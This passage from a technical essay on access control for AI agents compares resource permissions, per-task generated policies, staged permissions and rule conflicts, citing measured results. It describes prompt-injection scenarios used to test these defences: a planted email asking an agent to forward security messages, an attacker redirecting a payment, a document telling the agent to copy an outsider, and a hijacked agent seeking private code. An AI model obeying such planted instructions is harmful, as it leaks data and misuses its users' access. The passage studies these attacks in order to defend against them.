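The credential allows a much larger set:

{send *S* to Alice, send *S* to Bob, send the payroll file to Bob, …}

The larger set doesn't fit inside the smaller one, so the condition fails even if the agent never writes to Bob. The company can fix this by having the mail service, or an enforcement point in front of it, check the recipient and content. Blocking all mail would also satisfy the condition, because an empty set fits inside any other. The condition protects only the user's limits, so the company has to test separately whether the agent can still do its work.

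The translation α also has to be right. A tool might start forwarding copies to an outside service while its name and arguments stay the same, and a check based on the old description would miss the disclosure. Zhou and Zhang suggest "effect contracts" that list what a tool may read, send and change. Someone must review the contract when the tool changes.

For rules about order, the same condition applies to whole histories. A history in which the agent installs package X and nobody sends a notice violates the install policy. Controls that allow the installation but can't ensure that a notice follows therefore fail the condition, which is another form of Schneider's limit.

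### Permissions on resources

One way to address the naming problem is to attach permissions to the resources an agent affects. Sharma and Grossman (2026), in *AC4A*, arrange these resources in trees. A calendar, for example, contains years, which contain months, which contain days. A permission combines a place in the tree with an action such as "read". The application supplies a function that works out which permissions each call needs. AC4A subtracts the permissions the agent already has and allows the call only if none remain. If a call reads events from 1 January to 15 February and the agent has permission only for January, the permission for 1 to 15 February remains, so AC4A blocks the call.

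A company could define "software on host 12" as a resource and require the same permission for the install tool, the package command and the container. The function for `install_package` would be easy to write, but the one for `setup.sh` would have to predict what the script will do. Sharma and Grossman suggest requiring broad permissions for undescribed calls, which would block the script but also many harmless ones. AC4A can't check whether an application describes its calls correctly.

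Sharma and Grossman demonstrated AC4A on a game and a flight booking. In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) then measured AC4A on 97 AgentDojo tasks. They tested each defence on calls that the task didn't need and recorded which ones it would have allowed, whether or not an agent would make them. In one task, the agent has to update the rent payment, transaction 7, while an attacker wants it to redirect transaction 6 with the same tool. A rule based on tool names has to either allow both calls or block both.

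The score weights each unneeded call by its possible harm, from 1 for a reversible read to 27 for an irreversible action that involves money or another person. If there is one call of each kind and a defence allows only the read, it leaves 1/28 of the total weight, or 3.6%, open. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the policies for the AC4A and Progent results in the table.

| Defence | Unneeded calls allowed, by harm | Needed calls allowed | Tasks completed without and with it |
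|---|---|---|---|
| List of the tool names each task needs | 35.5% | 100% | Not measured |
| AC4A | 11.1% | 71.5% | 85.6%, 50.5% |
| Progent, updating its policy | 10.3% | 90.2% | 87.6%, 87.6% |
| Progent, with its first policy frozen | 16.1% | 88.8% | Not measured |
| Exact rules based on the correct solution | 0.2% | 91% | Not measured |

Even a perfect list of tool names left more than a third of the weighted harm possible. AC4A, which sets permissions on resources, left much less, but the agent completed far fewer tasks. When the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote AC4A's permissions, completion fell to 39.2%. The loss may be due to when the permissions were written rather than to their being set on resources, because the model had to write them from the user's request and the tool descriptions before the agent had read anything. Progent revised its policy as results came in and had no overall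 drop in task completion.

The last row shows that tight rules exist for these tasks, but Sharma and colleagues based them on the correct solutions, which a policy author doesn't have in advance.

### Rules that cover a whole class

A rule can also cover a class whose members change. In an example from Joshi and colleagues, a policy bans agents from reading protected health information. A separate file classifies children's cancer records as health records, and health records as protected health information. When someone adds genetic test results to the same class, the ban applies to them without any change to the policy.

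A company could similarly create a class called "software installation", put package commands and container starts in it, and attach the duty to the class, so the author wouldn't have to copy the duty into every rule. But someone would still have to add each new kind of installation, and the software that intercepts calls would have to recognise it. If that software labels `setup.sh` as "run a script", the duty doesn't apply. Joshi and colleagues show how the inheritance works but don't measure how many new types it would cover.

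Inheritance is also riskier for permissions than for bans and duties. In Sharma and Grossman's calendar, a developer can add "working hours" under each day, and every agent with permission for the day automatically gets access to them. Extending a ban this way usually blocks a call at worst, while extending a permission gives the agent access that nobody considered when granting it. A company could let bans and duties extend automatically but review each new type before existing permissions cover it.

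### A policy for each task

Policy authors could avoid predicting every task if software wrote a new policy for each one. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a system that does this. A language model reads the user's request and some trusted facts, such as file names and email addresses, then writes limits on each tool and a reason for each limit. A conventional program enforces the limits. If a user named Alice asks the agent to reply to urgent work emails, the policy might let it send mail from her to work addresses when the subject contains "urgent", and ban deletion. The policy-writing model never reads the emails, so an attacker can't use an email to change the policy.

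The agent completed an average of 14.0 of 20 file and email tasks without a policy and 12.0 with Conseca. It completed 12.2 under a fixed policy that banned only deletion and none under one that banned all changes. Tsai and Bagdasarian also planted an email asking for security messages to be forwarded. With Conseca, the agent could forward them only when the user had asked it to perform the tasks in urgent emails. The policy that banned only deletion never blocked the forwarding.

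CapScope also has a model write permissions at the start, based on the request and the names of the project's files. Bouras and colleagues tested it on five code-repair tasks that contained planted instructions. The agent carried out the planted action in 3 of 75 runs with CapScope, compared with 33 to 47 of 75 under the other set-ups. It completed 68 repairs with CapScope and 68 to 72 under the others. Generated policies can therefore work well when the request and the file names show most of what the agent will need.

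Conditions written in advance work less well when the agent has to discover what it needs. Tsai and Bagdasarian give the example of the request "carry out the tasks requested in my manager's email", where the necessary actions are in a message that the policy writer isn't allowed to read. The model writing the policy can also guess wrong. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) summarises a benchmark on which leading models both withheld access that tasks required and granted access they didn't. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that Conseca's guarantee assumes the policy-writing model is safe.

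Conseca's policies limit calls and their arguments but don't require the agent to do anything, so a generated policy could permit the installation without requiring the notice. The company should write the install rule itself and use the generated policy only to remove permissions.

### Permission to look first

The company can leave some details open when the task begins, as long as it settles them before the agent acts. Zhou and Zhang propose authorising limited exploration first. On host 12, the agent could read the logs, the configuration and the list of installed packages but change nothing. If it finds that a library is missing, it asks to install package X on host 12. The policy author can write the rule for such requests in advance, leaving the package and host blank until the exploration identifies them.

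An agent may use what it reads to fill in missing details, but not to widen its permission. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a trusted directory can establish that Alice is the approved contact, but an instruction in a document to "also copy Bob" can't make Bob an approved contact. Likewise, the package database can show which version of package X fits, but a project file can't authorise an installation on host 13. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) recommends that agents resolve vague references in a task before they submit it for authorisation. Its test set pairs vague tasks with resolved versions to check that the system blocks calls from the vague tasks and allows calls from the resolved ones.

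Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, put a price on permissions so that an agent has a reason to ask for them late and return them early. Reading has a weight of 1 and writing a weight of 3. A multiplier rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination of untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send or change things outside. In their example, an agent that has already read untrusted messages must repair a program in a public code repository:

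- reading the code costs 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute
- reading and writing costs 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute

The agent reads for six minutes and then also gets write access for six. A surcharge for repeated requests raises the second price to about 14, so the total is

6 × 1.5 + 6 × 14 = 93 units

Asking for both permissions at the start and keeping them for 20 minutes would cost 240. These numbers come from a short simulation with illustrative parameters, so they don't show that a real agent would respond to the prices.

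Asking for permissions step by step seems to lose little compared with planning them all at once. Xu found that asking step by step produced a smallest possible grant for the whole job in 98.8% to 99.5% of 23,448 generated Google workflows. The result may not hold for Microsoft's tables, because Google's rarely allow more than one smallest grant.

The main drawback is interruption. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Some of those approvals were surely right, but a person who nearly always says yes may not be reading closely. Parkinson and colleagues would let software grant extensions within an outer limit that the owner sets in advance. AC4A has a mode with no such limit, in which software writes and grants whatever permission is missing. Sharma and Grossman warn that this mode offers no security beyond a log.

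Exploration has its own risks, because the agent still has the information after its access expires. In Parkinson and colleagues' scheme, an agent that has read both untrusted messages and private code can't publish anything for the rest of the session. This prevents an attacker from using the agent to leak the code, but it also blocks a developer with a legitimate reason to move private code into a public project, unless the owner approves an exception.

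### Four hundred notices a day

Suppose the rule detects every installation and agents make 400 a day. Over an eight-hour day, the security officer would get a notice every 72 seconds on average and, at 30 seconds each, spend 3 hours and 20 minutes reading them. The officer would probably stop reading them. Tsai and Bagdasarian make a similar point about limits on single actions, noting that emails that are harmless individually can together flood an inbox.

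A daily summary alone would break the 60-second deadline, but the company can split the duty in two. The system records each installation in the officer's database within 60 seconds, and the officer gets a summary at the end of the day. If the 400 installations are 8 packages on 50 hosts each, the summary has 8 lines. An unapproved package or an unusual host triggers an immediate alert.

Grouping requests has helped with approvals in simulation. Parkinson and colleagues modelled a hijacked agent that kept asking for access to private code. Their system combined 22 requests into one, so the owner would have seen a single request for 22 repositories during a task that only involved summarising messages. That is easier to notice than 22 separate prompts. But a summary can hide a problem, for example if one of 50 hosts got a different version of the package. A summary should therefore group only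 installations that match in every detail the officer cares about.

### A duty to notify and a ban on mail

Rules written by different departments can also contradict each other. Suppose that after a data leak, the company bans agents from sending email, but the install rule still requires them to notify the officer by email. An agent that installs package X must then break one rule or the other.

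A priority rule like the ones in AgenticRei's payments policy could settle this:

```
Ban A:         agents may not send email.

Permission B:  an agent that owes an installation notice
               may email it to the security officer.

Priority:      B overrides A.
```

This isn't always the best answer, because a hijacked agent could hide stolen data in a notice. The company has other options:

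| Choice | Result | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Let B override the ban | The agent emails the notice | Leaves a small opening for a leak |
| Use another channel | The system files a ticket | The duty must say "notify", not "email" |
| Waive the duty | Nobody sends a notice | The officer doesn't learn about package X |
| Refuse the installation | No duty arises | The repair has to wait |

Refusing the request works only if the ban is already in force when the agent asks to install. If the ban comes later, only the other three choices remain. If the enforcement layer sends the notice, there is no conflict, because the ban applies only to agents.

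A policy's author can't work through every conflict this carefully. A policy with 200 rules has 19,900 pairs (200 × 199 / 2) that might conflict. Joshi and colleagues want software to check policies for conflicts before use, and suggest that language models could translate written requirements into rules if a formal check follows. The system still needs a default for conflicts that these checks miss. It could refuse the action if it finds the conflict before acting, and alert a person if it finds the conflict afterwards.

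### Tasks that still fit the older models

Many agents need only existing access control. Tsai and Bagdasarian expect it to suit agents that resemble ordinary limited-purpose applications, such as one that installs monthly updates from a fixed list, through one tool and without a shell. The company knows every action and host, and software can detect each event that creates a duty. A refund agent with one payment tool is similar, even if it talks to customers in free text, because the tool limits what it can do.

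The older models are harder to apply when the agent has a general shell, can delegate to agents outside the policy, or has to read something before anyone can say what it should do next. Often only part of a job is open-ended. For example, an agent can diagnose a fault freely with read-only access, then repair it through a few narrow tools to which the older models still apply.

### A benchmark for the boundary

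To find out where written rules stop working, researchers could keep the install rule fixed and give the agent more and more freedom. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) uses a related method, changing one aspect of a task while preserving the structure of what the agent is authorised to do. The levels could be:

1. one install tool
2. a shell with package commands
3. scripts and containers
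4. requests to other agents
5. a new tool that appears after the policy authors have finished

Rule writers would see examples from the first two levels, write their rules and then leave them unchanged. Researchers would use the same tasks to compare rules on tool names, permissions on resources, class hierarchies, generated policies and staged permission.

Zhou and Zhang recommend pairing each task with an explicit grant and separate rules for judging the effects, so that an agent can succeed with any authorised plan. To test limits on installing software, researchers could compare each host before and after the run and count any new software, however it got there. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) points out that users rarely list what is off-limits, and that writing the limits into the prompt turns the test into a text-matching exercise.

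The most important measures would be the share of installations that create the right duty and the share of authorised tasks that the agent completes. Either alone is easy to game. For example, blocking everything prevents every missed duty. Researchers should also test the controls on unneeded calls that the agent never makes, as Sharma and colleagues did, because a cautious agent could otherwise make a loose policy look safe.

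The benchmark should also include conflicts and heavy workloads. Some runs could introduce the mail ban before an installation and others just after it. Security officers could receive 4, 40 or 400 notices a day, either as separate messages or as a summary, with one notice reporting an unapproved package. If they found that notice among 40 separate messages but missed it among 400, the company would know roughly when to switch to summaries.
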